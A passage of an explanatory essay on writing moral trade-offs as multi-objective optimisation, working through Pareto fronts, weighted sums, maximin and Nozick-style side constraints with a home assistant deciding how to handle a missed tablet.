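# Modelling Ethical Trade-offs as Multi-Objective Optimisation with Constraints

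## How is a moral choice written as an optimisation problem?

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics for choosing among options when more than one quantity matters. Engineers use it to balance an engine's power against its fuel consumption, and investors use it to balance expected return against risk. Since the 1960s, some philosophers and economists have applied its tools, or similar ones, to moral and political choices, where the quantities are values such as health, liberty or equality.

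Moral choices are hard when two values conflict. A nurse may be able to protect a patient's health only by overriding the patient's wishes, and a government may be able to even out incomes only by slowing growth. Writing such a choice as an optimisation problem means stating the options, how well each does on each value, and which ones a moral rule forbids. Some options can then be ruled out because another permitted option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Usually several options remain, and most of the philosophical dispute is about how to choose among them.

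An example is a home assistant, a device that can speak to its user and send messages to the user's carer. One evening the user has not taken a prescribed tablet, and the assistant can do one of six things.

| Option | What the assistant does | Health | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says nothing | 0 | 10 |
| B | Reminds the user once | 4 | 9 |
| C | Reminds the user every ten minutes | 6 | 5 |
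| D | Makes an emotional appeal | 9 | 3 |
| E | Alerts the carer, who gives the tablet | 10 | 0 |
| F | Sounds an alarm the user will probably switch off | 3 | 4 |

Health measures how well an option protects the user's health, and autonomy measures how far it leaves the decision to the user. Both are scored from 0 to 10, and the scores are invented. Saying nothing scores 10 for autonomy because nobody interferes, and 0 for health because the user doesn't take the tablet. Calling the carer scores 10 for health and 0 for autonomy. The alarm scores low on both because it harasses the user and probably doesn't get them to take the tablet.

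### The parts of the model

Write X for the set of options, here A to F. An objective is a quantity the decision-maker wants as much of as possible, and in the mathematics it is a function that assigns a number to every option. With k objectives, each option x has a list of k scores:

f(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₖ(x))

In the example k is 2, the first objective is health, the second is autonomy, and f(B) = (4, 9).

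Autonomy can be scored using only comparisons between options. *Value pluralism, trade-offs and efficiencies* (Hoberg and Baumgärtner, 2014) defines a value as a consideration by which one state of affairs is at least as good as another. If this comparison covers every pair of states, is transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z), and has no sudden jumps, a standard proof from the economics of utility guarantees that some function assigns higher numbers to better states and equal numbers to equally good ones. With only six options, the condition about jumps isn't needed. B's autonomy score of 9 and C's score of 5 therefore need only mean that B leaves the user freer than C does.

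A constraint is a condition an option must meet to be allowed at all. Its general form is

gⱼ(x) ≥ cⱼ

which reads: on the quantity gⱼ, the option must reach at least the level cⱼ. "Leave the user at least 3 points of autonomy" is a constraint of this form, and it rules out E. A constraint can also concern something outside the table, such as whether the user has agreed to let the assistant contact the carer. Constraints are the natural home for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called side constraints, moral limits on what an agent may do as opposed to goals the agent should promote.

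The feasible set S contains the options that meet every constraint:

S = {x ∈ X : gⱼ(x) ≥ cⱼ for every j}

Without constraints, all six options are feasible. With the autonomy floor of 3, five are.

One option x dominates another, y, when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(y) for at least one i

The single reminder (B) dominates the alarm (F) because it scores higher on both health (4 against 3) and autonomy (9 against 4). C also dominates F, with 6 for health and 5 for autonomy. Someone who cares only about these two values therefore has no reason to sound the alarm, whichever value they put first.

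The Pareto front, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of feasible options that no other feasible option dominates:

P = {x ∈ S : no y ∈ S dominates x}

Without constraints, A to E form the front. From A to E, health rises (0, 4, 6, 9, 10) while autonomy falls (10, 9, 5, 3, 0), so moving between any two of these options improves one value and worsens the other. None of them therefore dominates another, and F doesn't dominate any of them.

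F, the alarm, is off the front because B and C are available, but not every option on the front dominates it. Compared with saying nothing, the alarm gains 3 points of health and loses 6 of autonomy, so neither dominates the other. If the user had forbidden plain reminders, B and C would leave the feasible set, no remaining option would dominate F, and F would join A, D and E on the front.

Hoberg and Baumgärtner call a state of affairs on the front "value-efficient". With two values, moving along the front to gain more of one means having less of the other. With three or more, two values can rise together along the front if a third falls. In their example, income equality and mobility between generations both increase while national income falls. A joint rise in two values therefore does not prove that an improvement was available without loss to any other value.

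They also define the opportunity cost of a value, the least amount of another value that one must give up to gain a unit of it. In the tablet case, the opportunity cost of a point of health is a quarter of a point of autonomy from A to B, 2 points from B to C, about two thirds of a point from C to D, and 3 points from D to E. These figures make sense only if a point of health is the same size at the bottom of the scale as at the top. A ranking alone does not guarantee this, so opportunity costs require more of the scores than dominance does.

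### Why more than one objective?

An alternative is to have the assistant maximise only the user's welfare. This follows value monism, the view that there is only one fundamental value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, many utilitarians are monists who hold that this value is well-being or pleasure, and that friendship or knowledge matters only insofar as it contributes to it.

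A monist can still use the table by treating health and autonomy as two ingredients of welfare. In principle, there is then a right answer about how much of one makes up for a loss of the other, namely the amount that leaves total welfare unchanged. Value pluralists deny that there is any deeper value that could determine such trade-offs. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas most often associated with pluralism, treated liberty, equality and justice as distinct values. For a pluralist, a list of separate scores therefore represents the choice more faithfully, and combining them into a single total needs a defence.

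W. D. Ross defended a pluralism about duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He argued that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier one overrides it. Producing the most good is one of them, but only one principle among others, as Rawls stresses in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), and Ross left the balancing to intuition. A duty-based theory need not be pluralist, since Kant is usually read as deriving all duties from one principle.

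Ross's duties take some work to fit into the model. Hoberg and Baumgärtner define a value as a way of comparing states of affairs, which leaves out rules and procedures, and they think relations between values matter most for consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results. If the assistant has promised never to call the carer, the duty to keep that promise is not obviously a quantity to increase. A modeller can score each option by how well it honours the promise, or can turn the promise into a constraint and remove E from the feasible set. The two treatments can lead to different choices.

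Even the autonomy column requires a broad idea of a result. If the user swallows the tablet either way, their body ends up in much the same state after an emotional appeal as after a visit from the carer. The two autonomy scores differ because of how the user came to take the tablet. The example therefore needs a notion like Amartya Sen's "comprehensive outcome", which counts the actions and motives that led to a result as part of the result, rather than the narrower notion that Hoberg and Baumgärtner use.

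### Barry's indifference curves

The idea of drawing moral trade-offs as an economist would comes largely from the British political theorist Brian Barry. Weale (2010) recounts in a memoir, *Brian Michael Barry*, that the young Barry found Oxford's politics teaching thin and went to Harvard, where he attended Thomas Schelling's course on game theory. A few years later, in *Political Argument*, Barry (1965) proposed that people trade off principles such as equity and efficiency the way shoppers trade off goods.

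*Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory* (Carter, 2005) retells an example in which a diner has three potatoes for the main course and no grapes for dessert. The diner will give up one potato for five grapes, might want twenty for the second, and would not trade the last for any number, because that would leave only dessert. The diner's preferences are definite, but there is no fixed exchange rate between potatoes and grapes.

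An indifference curve records such preferences by joining all the combinations that a person regards as equally good. Rawls, who credits Barry with the device, puts total satisfaction in a society on one axis and equality on the other. A point above and to the right of another is better on both counts, so it dominates the other. The curves slope downwards because a loss of equality must be offset by a gain in satisfaction, and they cannot cross if the person's judgements are consistent. The slope at any point gives the relative weight of the two principles there. As equality falls, each further loss takes a larger gain in satisfaction to offset.

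Indifference curves can be used to choose between options on the Pareto front, which the front alone does not rank. If the user's daughter regards two options as equally good whenever health multiplied by autonomy gives the same number, B scores 36, C 30, D 27, F 12, and A and E 0, so she prefers B, the single reminder. Her brother cares more about health and multiplies by it twice. His scores are 243 for D, 180 for C, 144 for B, 36 for F, and 0 for A and E, so he prefers D, the emotional appeal. Like the diner with the last potato, neither will accept a complete loss of one value for any amount of the other. Both rules are scalarisations, which turn several scores into one number. The most common scalarisation, the weighted sum, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

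Carter concludes, against Berlin and the philosopher David Wiggins, that a pluralist can use this method to reach determinate answers to moral questions. He thinks this answers a long-standing complaint against pluralism. Carter (1999), in *Moral theory and global population*, had already used indifference curves in several dimensions to ask how many people there should be, a question on which total and average happiness can favour different answers. In the later article he lays the surfaces of indifference over the frontier of what is possible. The highest surface that still reaches the frontier touches it at a point he calls T, which is the outcome to aim for.

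He is right that they can, once the curves are known. Even then, the answer is unique only if the surfaces are well behaved, because a frontier with a dent could touch the same surface twice. But the daughter and the son each have a determinate answer, and their answers differ. Carter's T is best relative to a set of values and a willingness to trade them off, and the geometry does not determine whose willingness should count.

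Rawls used the term "intuitionism" for any view with several first principles and no rule of priority among them. He observed that intuitionists can accept indifference curves as a description of how a person balances principles, but deny that any ethical criterion makes one set of curves more reasonable than another. Rawls granted that they might be right and that nothing in their position is irrational. Still, he thought a conception of justice without an account of its weights was "half a conception", because two people whose curves differ have no further basis for argument.

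Hoberg and Baumgärtner attribute to Barry a distinction between two questions: which combinations of values are feasible, and which are desirable. They report that some economists consider the first more urgent, because settling the facts can by itself narrow a moral disagreement. Answering only the first question may therefore be useful. The siblings, for example, can agree to discard the alarm before either has persuaded the other.

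### Is weighing the same as maximising?

Some ethicists think the language of optimisation misdescribes moral thought. *Trade-Offs Versus Optimization* (2020), a blog post by a writer who works on ethics, uses the shortage of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. One policy was to allocate care to maximise additional healthy years of life. This works against disabled patients, whose years may not count as fully healthy, and against poor and Black patients in the United States, who are more likely to arrive with worse health. The post instead proposes treating future years of life as one consideration alongside fairness and justice, and using judgement to balance them.

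The writer occasionally hears the reply that, properly framed, "everything is an optimization problem", because life-years, fairness and justice can be combined into one notion of overall goodness and that can be maximised. The writer concedes that this may be correct at some deep conceptual level, and mentions a technical result by which any set of ethical judgements can be recast as maximising something. The writer's objections to talking this way are practical. Optimising has a "veneer of objectivity" that hides the judgements inside it. Calling a decision optimal makes it easy to forget that somebody lost out. And people who set out to optimise tend to focus on whatever they can easily measure.

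These are good reasons to be wary of a single total, but they have less force against this model, which need not contain one. A Pareto front leaves out dominated policies and does not rank the rest. If we compare the ventilator policies on healthy years and fairness to disabled patients, the policy that saves the most healthy years may well be on the front, but so may policies that save fewer years and treat disabled patients better. In this sense, a person can optimise over several objectives and still have to decide how to weigh them. Maximisers need not be monists either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some consequentialists want to maximise several goods, including justice and equality.

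Separate scores also show the loss that, according to the post, people should remember. Choosing D over B gains 5 points of health but gives up 6 of autonomy, whereas a single total would show only which option is better overall.

Dominance requires only a ranking of the options on each value. A to E still form the front if the six health scores, from lowest to highest, become 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, or 1, 2, 50, 51, 52 and 1,000. The modeller has to judge that an emotional appeal leaves the user less free than repeated reminders do, but not yet by how much. A preference for what is measurable can still distort the model earlier, when somebody decides which values to include.

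That decision is a moral judgement, and the post's first complaint is valid here. Suppose the modeller adds a third objective, getting the attention of a user who is hard of hearing, and gives the alarm 9 and both kinds of reminder 5. B and C no longer dominate F, the alarm, so it is now on the front. Hoberg and Baumgärtner call efficiency of this kind uncontroversial because it requires no weighing of one value against another. They are right about the weighing, but if the list of objectives omits something important, options that should have been considered will be discarded.

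The Pareto front avoids the objection because it assumes so little, but this also limits its use. Sen pointed out that dominance gives only an incomplete ordering. In the tablet case it eliminates just one option of six. Saying nothing and sending for the carer are both on the front, so dominance gives no reason to prefer either. The assistant still has to act tonight, so whoever programs it must add a constraint, a set of weights or a human judgement. If health and autonomy share no common unit, there may be no right set of weights.

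## How do weights combine several values into one score?

The usual way to get a single answer out of a Pareto front is the weighted sum. With k values, an option's total is:

W(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The missed tablet involves two values, so if health has weight w, autonomy has weight 1 − w. The single reminder (B) scores 4 for health and 9 for autonomy, so its weighted total is 4w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 5w.

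| Option | Total | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: says nothing | 10 − 10w | **9** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B: one reminder | 9 − 5w | 8.5 | **6.5** | 6 | 4.5 |
| C: reminders every ten minutes | 5 + w | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| D: emotional appeal | 3 + 6w | 3.6 | 6 | **6.6** | 8.4 |
| E: alerts the carer | 10w | 1 | 5 | 6 | **9** |
| F: alarm | 4 − w | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

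Saying nothing scores best when w is below 0.2. B scores best from 0.2 to 6/11 (about 0.55), the emotional appeal (D) from 6/11 to 0.75, and the call to the carer (E) above 0.75. At each boundary, the options on either side tie.

The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate between health and autonomy. One point of health is worth w/(1 − w) points of autonomy, or 1.5 points when w = 0.6. Moving from B to D gains 5 points of health and loses 6 of autonomy, which is 1.2 points of autonomy for each point of health. Since 1.2 is less than 1.5, the move raises the score. Unlike the rate for the diner with the potatoes, this rate is constant, the same for the first point of autonomy as for the last. The indifference curves of a weighted sum are therefore parallel straight lines on a graph.

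*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the Ethical Consequence Engine, a robot controller from the Bristol Robotics Lab that simulates the outcome of each possible move. It scores each move on how close people come to danger, how close the robot comes to danger and how close the robot gets to its goal. The robot makes the move with the highest weighted sum of these scores. The weights contain a moral judgement, because the designers meant a person's safety to count for more than the robot's.

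### Why repeated reminders never win

If every weight is above zero, the winner is always on the Pareto front, because a dominated option has a lower total than the option that dominates it. But some options on the front can't win at any weight. Reminding the user every ten minutes (C) is one of them. B has a higher total than C whenever w is below 2/3, and D has a higher total than C whenever w is above 0.4. Together, these ranges cover every weight. C comes closest at w = 6/11, where its total is 8/11 of a point below the highest.

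This is because each point of health gained requires giving up 2 points of autonomy when moving from B to C, but only two thirds of a point when moving from C to D. Anyone willing to make the first trade will also make the second, so nobody with a fixed exchange rate stops at C.

The same thing is visible on a graph:

```
autonomy
10 |A . . .
 9 |        . . B
 8 |               .
 7 |                 .
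 6 |                    .
 5 |                  C   .
 4 |         F               .
 3 |                           D
 2 |                            .
 1 |                             .
 0 |                              E
   +--------------------------------
    0     2     4     6     8     10  health
```

The dots trace the upper right edge of the convex hull, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the six lettered options. Options with equal totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best option is the last one this line touches as it slides up and to the right. C lies in a dent below the edge. At C's health score of 6, the edge is at 6.6 on the autonomy axis, while C scores only 5.

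Mathematicians call an option "supported" if some set of weights can select it. Weighted sums generally find only supported options, as Ceyhan (2026) notes in passing in *ParetoChat*. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, every option on the front is supported if the attainable scores, together with all scores worse than them, form a region without dents.

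When the whole front curves inwards, weighted sums find only its two ends, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024). Take three options that score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Equal weights give them 5, 4 and 5, and any other weights raise the score of one end above 5. No weights select the compromise, which is awkward in ethics, where people often want one.

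One reply is that C should lose. If the assistant gave a single reminder on 60% of evenings and made an emotional appeal on the other 40%, the user would average 6 points of health and 6.6 of autonomy, which is better than C. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon describe learning methods that mix policies at random in this way in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*. But on any one evening the user gets either a reminder or an emotional appeal, so the better average does little to satisfy somebody who objects to emotional appeals.

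### Weights mean nothing without scales

The effect of giving health and autonomy equal weight depends on the scales used to score them, so equal weights aren't necessarily neutral. With w at 0.5, B beats D by 6.5 to 6. If the modeller scores autonomy from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, every autonomy score is halved. B's total falls to 4.25 and D's to 5.25, so the assistant makes an emotional appeal even though the options haven't changed. Giving autonomy twice the weight of health puts B ahead again.

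"Health matters twice as much as autonomy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much health and how much autonomy are being compared. The result of a worked example from Deschamps and colleagues also depends on the units used. A self-driving car approaches a speed bump, and its passenger, who has a bad back and is in no hurry, puts weights of 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on saving money and 0.4 on comfort. Braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on the three, for a total of 1. Accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1, for a total of 0, so the car brakes. If the engineers had recorded speed in units a third of the size, tripling its scores, braking would total 0.92 and accelerating 1, so the car would speed up even though the passenger's weights were the same.

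A common remedy is to rescale every column so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 10. The effect of a weight then depends on which options are on the list, so removing a losing option can change which of the others wins. At w = 0.6, the emotional appeal (D) wins. The modeller then adds the autonomy floor of 3, which removes the call to the carer, and rescales the columns over the remaining options. B's scores become about 4.4 and 8.6, and D's become 10 and 0, so B wins by 6.1 to 6.

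These difficulties also arise in practice. Ceyhan works at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, whose systems assign couriers to orders while balancing aims such as cost and service quality. Ceyhan reports that even managers who are willing to supply numerical weights find them hard to interpret, because scales and units affect the resulting decision, and that tuning the weights may take many expensive attempts.

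According to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), the weighted sum is also the dominant practical method for training language models on several kinds of human preference at once, such as helpfulness and safety, but one of its faults is sensitivity to scale. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) mentions a method that normalises each reward's training signal separately before adding the signals. This reduces the influence of arbitrary units, but it doesn't determine how much safety a gain in helpfulness is worth.

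### What adding the scores assumes

Like opportunity costs, a weighted sum requires more than a ranking. It needs an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts, as they do for degrees Celsius. If the modeller raises C's health score from 6 to 8.9, the six options keep the same order on health, since D still has 9. But at equal weights C now totals 6.95 and beats B. When only the order of the scores is meaningful, the modeller can often determine which option wins by choosing different numbers that keep the same order. The choice of zero point doesn't affect which option wins, because adding 3 to every autonomy score raises every total by the same amount.

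Adding also requires the values to be preferentially independent, meaning that the acceptable trade-off between any of them does not depend on the level of the others. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that an additive score can reproduce a person's ranking of all combinations of three or more values if each value makes a difference, the ranking is transitive and has no sudden jumps, and every group of values is preferentially independent of the rest. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later brought the condition of preferential independence into applied decision analysis. With only two values, as in the tablet example, this condition is not enough, and the person's trade-offs in different parts of the table must also fit together in a particular way.

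Debreu's theorem guarantees only that some additive score exists, so it doesn't justify adding up whatever scores the modeller has written down. The user's daughter, for example, multiplies health by autonomy. She also has an additive score wherever both are above zero, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, but she disagrees with most weighted sums of the numbers in the table. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds a related gap in published applications, where some papers defend an additive score by citing preferential independence and never mention the assumptions about strength of preference that go with it.

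Consent is a moral case where independence fails. Suppose the assistant could send the user's full tablet record to a pharmacist, who would spot harmful combinations. Sending it would improve the user's health but reduce their privacy. Sending the record seems right if the user has agreed to it, but many people would say the assistant shouldn't send it without that agreement, even though the same amounts of health and privacy are at stake.

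No additive score can agree with both judgements. Write h and p for health and privacy if the assistant sends the record, h′ and p′ if it doesn't, and c for whether the user has consented. The comparison is between

v₁(h) + v₂(p) + v₃(c)  and  v₁(h′) + v₂(p′) + v₃(c)

and v₃(c) appears on both sides, so it cancels. Giving consent a larger weight makes no difference, because consent adds the same amount to both options. What consent does here is change how much the loss of privacy matters, and that is a different job from being one more good thing in the total.

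A modeller can keep using a weighted sum by redefining a value, for instance by replacing "privacy" with "privacy lost against the user's will". The autonomy scores already work a little like this. If the user had asked that morning for reminders every ten minutes, C would leave them much freer, and its autonomy score might rise from 5 to 8. C would then win for any w between 1/3 and 5/8. The total is still a weighted sum, but the moral judgement is now made when choosing the scores, where it is harder to see.

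The other way out is a richer formula. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derived more general forms, of which the additive score is a special case. With two values, the general form adds a term in which they are multiplied together:

k₁f₁(x) + k₂f₂(x) + k₁₂f₁(x)f₂(x)

When k₁₂ is zero, this is the ordinary sum. Otherwise, the level of one value changes how much a point of the other adds to the score, as seems to happen with consent and privacy. Keeney also discusses such formulas as approximations for cases where the assumptions fail. A weighted sum might likewise be defended as a rough guide when the values interact only slightly.

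### The smallest score and the product

Other scalarisations give different answers on the same table, and each goes with a different moral idea.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | B |
| Smallest score | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Product | 0 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 0 | 12 | B |

Under the equal-weights rule, values trade off at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain in one always makes up for a loss in another. A classical utilitarian adds up the welfare of different people in much the same way.

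The maximin rule is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. That option is C, the only one that scores at least 5 on both values. The moral idea is that nobody should sacrifice one value to improve another that is already better served. Rawls applied a similar idea to people when he argued that social and economic inequalities must work to the advantage of the worst-off.

The comparison with Rawls is closest when each objective is one person's interest. Deschamps and colleagues imagine a self-driving delivery truck with two clients. Each delivery to the first client scores (1, 0), each delivery to the second scores (0, 1), and the company judges the truck by whichever client has received less. The company must apply this rule to the running totals. If it applied the rule to single deliveries, each would score 0, the smaller of 1 and 0, and delivering would score no better than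 doing nothing. Even with totals, a truck that always acts the same way in the same place keeps serving one client, so its choices must also depend on whom it has served so far.

Maximin requires health and autonomy to be scored on comparable scales, because it compares the two scores directly. If the modeller halves the autonomy scores, B wins with a lowest score of 4. Maximin also ignores every score above the lowest, so an option with 10 for health and 5 for autonomy would only tie with C, although it dominates C.

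Adding weights gives the weighted Chebyshev rule, which measures how far an option falls short of the best score on each value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weight w on health, A wins when w is below 1/11, B from 1/11 to 5/11, C from 5/11 to 7/11, D from 7/11 to 10/11, and E above that. Every option on the front now wins at some weight, including the one in the dent. The tutorial *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) confirms that the rule can reach the whole front whatever its shape, but warns that it may also return options that aren't on the front. This happens when options tie, as in the case above, and a second criterion for breaking ties prevents it.

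The daughter's rule multiplies the scores, so doubling health makes up for halving autonomy, whatever the starting point. Losing a point lowers the product by a larger fraction when little of that value remains. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking, because halving every autonomy score halves every product and B still ranks first.

The product depends on where zero lies. If the modeller adds 5 to every autonomy score, the products become 0 for A, 56 for B, 60 for C, 72 for D, 50 for E and 27 for F, so D has the highest score. The product therefore requires a zero at which none of the value is left. It isn't obvious that calling the carer is such a point, since the user could still refuse to swallow the tablet.

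Using a product doesn't put C first either. The user's son multiplied by health twice, which gives health two thirds of the total exponent. C beats B only if health's share is above about 59%, but D beats C whenever that share is above about 56%.

### Are linear scores suited to ethics?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and three other researchers argued that maximising a single numerical reward could account for all of intelligence, and noted that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Peter Vamplew and others had already argued in 2018 that aligning AI with human goals is a problem with several objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that a weighted combination restricts which solutions a system can find, because no linear weighting favours an option in a dent in the Pareto front. A designer limited to linear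 weights can't get such an option, even if it is the trade-off people want.

This is correct, and C is an example, but the objection applies to linear scores, and the paper's title makes a broader claim. Maximin and the product also turn each option into one number, and maximin selects C. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that some rankings, such as those with a strict order of priority among the values, cannot be represented by giving each option a single number. That raises the general question of what a single objective can express, which needs separate treatment.

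Their ethical argument doesn't depend on the shape of the front. People disagree about what ethically optimal behaviour is, and their priorities change, so nobody should expect designers to specify the right reward on the first attempt. Most engineers who build self-driving cars are not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car, so the people who do decide need to see the available trade-offs. When something goes wrong, a system with a single reward can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward, whereas a system with separate objectives can show which objectives it traded against each other.

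A defender of weights can answer that the designer may choose them after seeing the results, so nobody has to decide in the abstract that health deserves 0.6. The designer can try a range of weights, find that they lead to A, B, D or E, decide that B is best, and set w to 0.4. Some methods make this search more efficient. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights between runs so that the solutions spread evenly along the front. Deschamps and colleagues describe an algorithm by Rodriguez-Soto and others that starts from a system of values and computes weights under which a reward-maximising agent will behave in line with it. The weights are then a means of getting the behaviour and needn't reflect how much anybody thinks each value matters.

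This is a good answer to the complaint that weights force people to decide too early, and it brings the two sides closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In the "review and adjust" cycle that Vamplew and colleagues propose, the choice also comes after the results are in. The system first computes the best policies for all possible ways of trading off the objectives, a person or a program then selects one, and an overseer reviews the outcome and can change the selection. The two sides still disagree about whether the designer should choose a policy from the whole front or choose a set of weights, which leaves out C.

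Vamplew and colleagues also seem too confident that using several objectives makes a system easier to understand. Dennis and Fisher agree that ethical reasoning by machines involves many objectives, but they think multi-objective optimisation makes it harder for people to inspect and verify, and favour explicit logical rules. Vamplew and colleagues seem right for six options and two values, since anyone can read the trade-off from the table. With eight objectives and thousands of policies, the person in charge is much less likely to be able to follow the trade-off.

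A designer who chooses the weights after seeing the results for one evening may get results they don't want on other evenings. Suppose they set w to 0.5 because B then wins, which leaves the decision to the user. On another night the user is already upset, so a reminder scores 4 for health and only 5 for autonomy. The only alternative is to call the carer, which scores 10 for health and 0 for autonomy. With the same weight, the totals are 4.5 for the reminder and 5 for the call, so the assistant calls the carer and takes the decision away from the user altogether. If the designer thinks the assistant should never go that far, they need to set a limit as well as a weight.

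## What does a constraint say that a weight does not?

Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of moral limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, an innocent bystander. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick holds that A must not kill B. B's right not to be killed is a side constraint on what A may do, and it holds even when breaking it would lead to fewer killings.

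Nozick contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise the total number of violations, counting worse ones more heavily. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives the example of someone who could calm a violent mob by punishing a person they know to be innocent. If the mob would otherwise violate more rights, a utilitarian about rights would punish the innocent person, but someone who accepts the side constraint would not.

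As optimisation problems, the two views look like this:

Utilitarianism of rights: minimise w₁v₁(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Side constraint: maximise f(x), subject to a(x) = 0

Here vᵢ(x) is the number of times anyone violates right i if the agent chooses x, and wᵢ is the weight of that right. The function f is whatever goal the agent has, and a(x) is the number of violations the agent commits by choosing x.

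Suppose three fraudsters will phone the user tonight, and each will lie to them. The home assistant can prevent this only by falsely telling the user that the phone is broken. If all lies count equally, the total is 1 if the assistant lies and 3 if it doesn't, so a utilitarian about rights would have it lie. A side constraint against lying removes that option from the feasible set because a(x) is 1 for the lie, and it would do so even if there were three hundred fraudsters.

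The two views differ in whose violations they count, and also in whether an agent may commit one violation to avoid committing more later. An agent that minimised its own violations over its lifetime would tell one lie tonight to avoid telling two tomorrow. A side constraint forbids this too, because it applies to each act separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* likewise describes a duty not to use people, under which preventing other such uses later cannot justify using a person now.

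### Why not minimise violations?

Many philosophers find this paradoxical because, if killing is so bad, it seems odd to forbid the one killing that would prevent three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the puzzle to the assumptions that an act is wrong because of its bad results and that the badness of several wrongs adds up. Nozick rejected the second assumption, writing that "no moral balancing act can take place" between separate people. A person may accept some pain now for a greater benefit later, but when A kills B to save others, B gets nothing in return.

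This would explain why B has no duty to sacrifice himself. Saying that A wrongs B by killing him goes further, and the encyclopedia's entry describes Nozick's case for that step as suggestive but not compelling. Other critics dislike the emphasis on the agent, who avoids doing wrong while the world gets much worse. A defender can answer that the constraint protects B, not A's conscience. But if B's right matters no more than the rights of X, Y and Z, the critic will ask why A may not violate one to protect three. Defenders usually answer that each agent has a duty not to commit violations, rather than a duty to minimise them. That makes the view consistent, though it mostly restates what the critic found puzzling. Some philosophers try to remove the puzzle by defining the goal to take account of the agent's own violations.

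Writing down a(x) also requires defining a violation. If a(x) counts deaths that the agent causes, it forbids turning a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, which most people think is permissible. If it counts uses of a person's body, labour or talents without consent, it permits turning the trolley but still forbids a surgeon to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a ban on using people doesn't cover killing somebody for no purpose, so a theory built on it needs other rules.

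### A floor under autonomy

Constraints can also limit quantities that come in degrees. Suppose the designer of the home assistant requires an autonomy score of at least 5 and, subject to that, maximises health:

maximise health(x), subject to autonomy(x) ≥ 5

The floor removes the emotional appeal (D), the call to the carer (E) and the alarm (F). Of the options left, saying nothing (A) scores 0 for health, the single reminder (B) scores 4 and reminders every ten minutes (C) score 6, so the assistant chooses C. The floor makes this choice possible by removing D, since no weighted sum over all six options can select C. Once D and E are gone, a weighted sum with more than two thirds of the weight on health also selects C.

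Other floors give the other options on the front. A floor of 0 gives E, 3 gives D, 9 gives B and 10 gives A. No value of the floor gives the alarm. As with the Chebyshev rule, breaking ties requires a second criterion.

If the modeller raised the health score of D, the emotional appeal, from 9 to 9,000, D would score highest under almost any weights, but the floor of 5 would still exclude it.

Lexical priority goes further than a floor. The assistant compares the options on the more important value and looks at the other only to break ties. It chooses A and says nothing if autonomy comes first, or chooses E and calls the carer if health does. No two options tie on either value, so the less important value never affects the choice.

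A heavy weight on autonomy gives the same answers as lexical priority on this table, but it can give different answers on others. With nine tenths of the weight on autonomy, A wins with a total of 9. Now add an option that scores 9.95 for autonomy and 9 for health. Its weighted total is 9.855, so it beats A. Under lexical priority for autonomy, A still wins, and the user goes without 9 points of health for an extra 0.05 points of autonomy.

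Rawls, who gave liberty this kind of priority, wrote that later principles will never come into play unless the earlier ones set definite requirements that people can fulfil. A designer can set such a requirement by counting autonomy only up to a threshold. If every score above 5 counts as 5, then A, B and C tie for first place, and health breaks the tie in favour of C. This thresholded rule gives the same choice as the floor whenever some option reaches the threshold. When none does, the floor rules out every option, while the thresholded rule picks the one with the most autonomy.

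### Doing the bare minimum

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe two weaknesses of using constraints to represent values. One is that a constraint gives no guidance within the feasible set. They compare it to a diet that forbids added sugar but allows everything else. In the tablet case, B and C both meet the floor of 5, so B's 4 extra points of autonomy don't affect the choice. Even if C's health score were only 4.1, the assistant would still choose C and nag the user every ten minutes to gain a tenth of a point in health.

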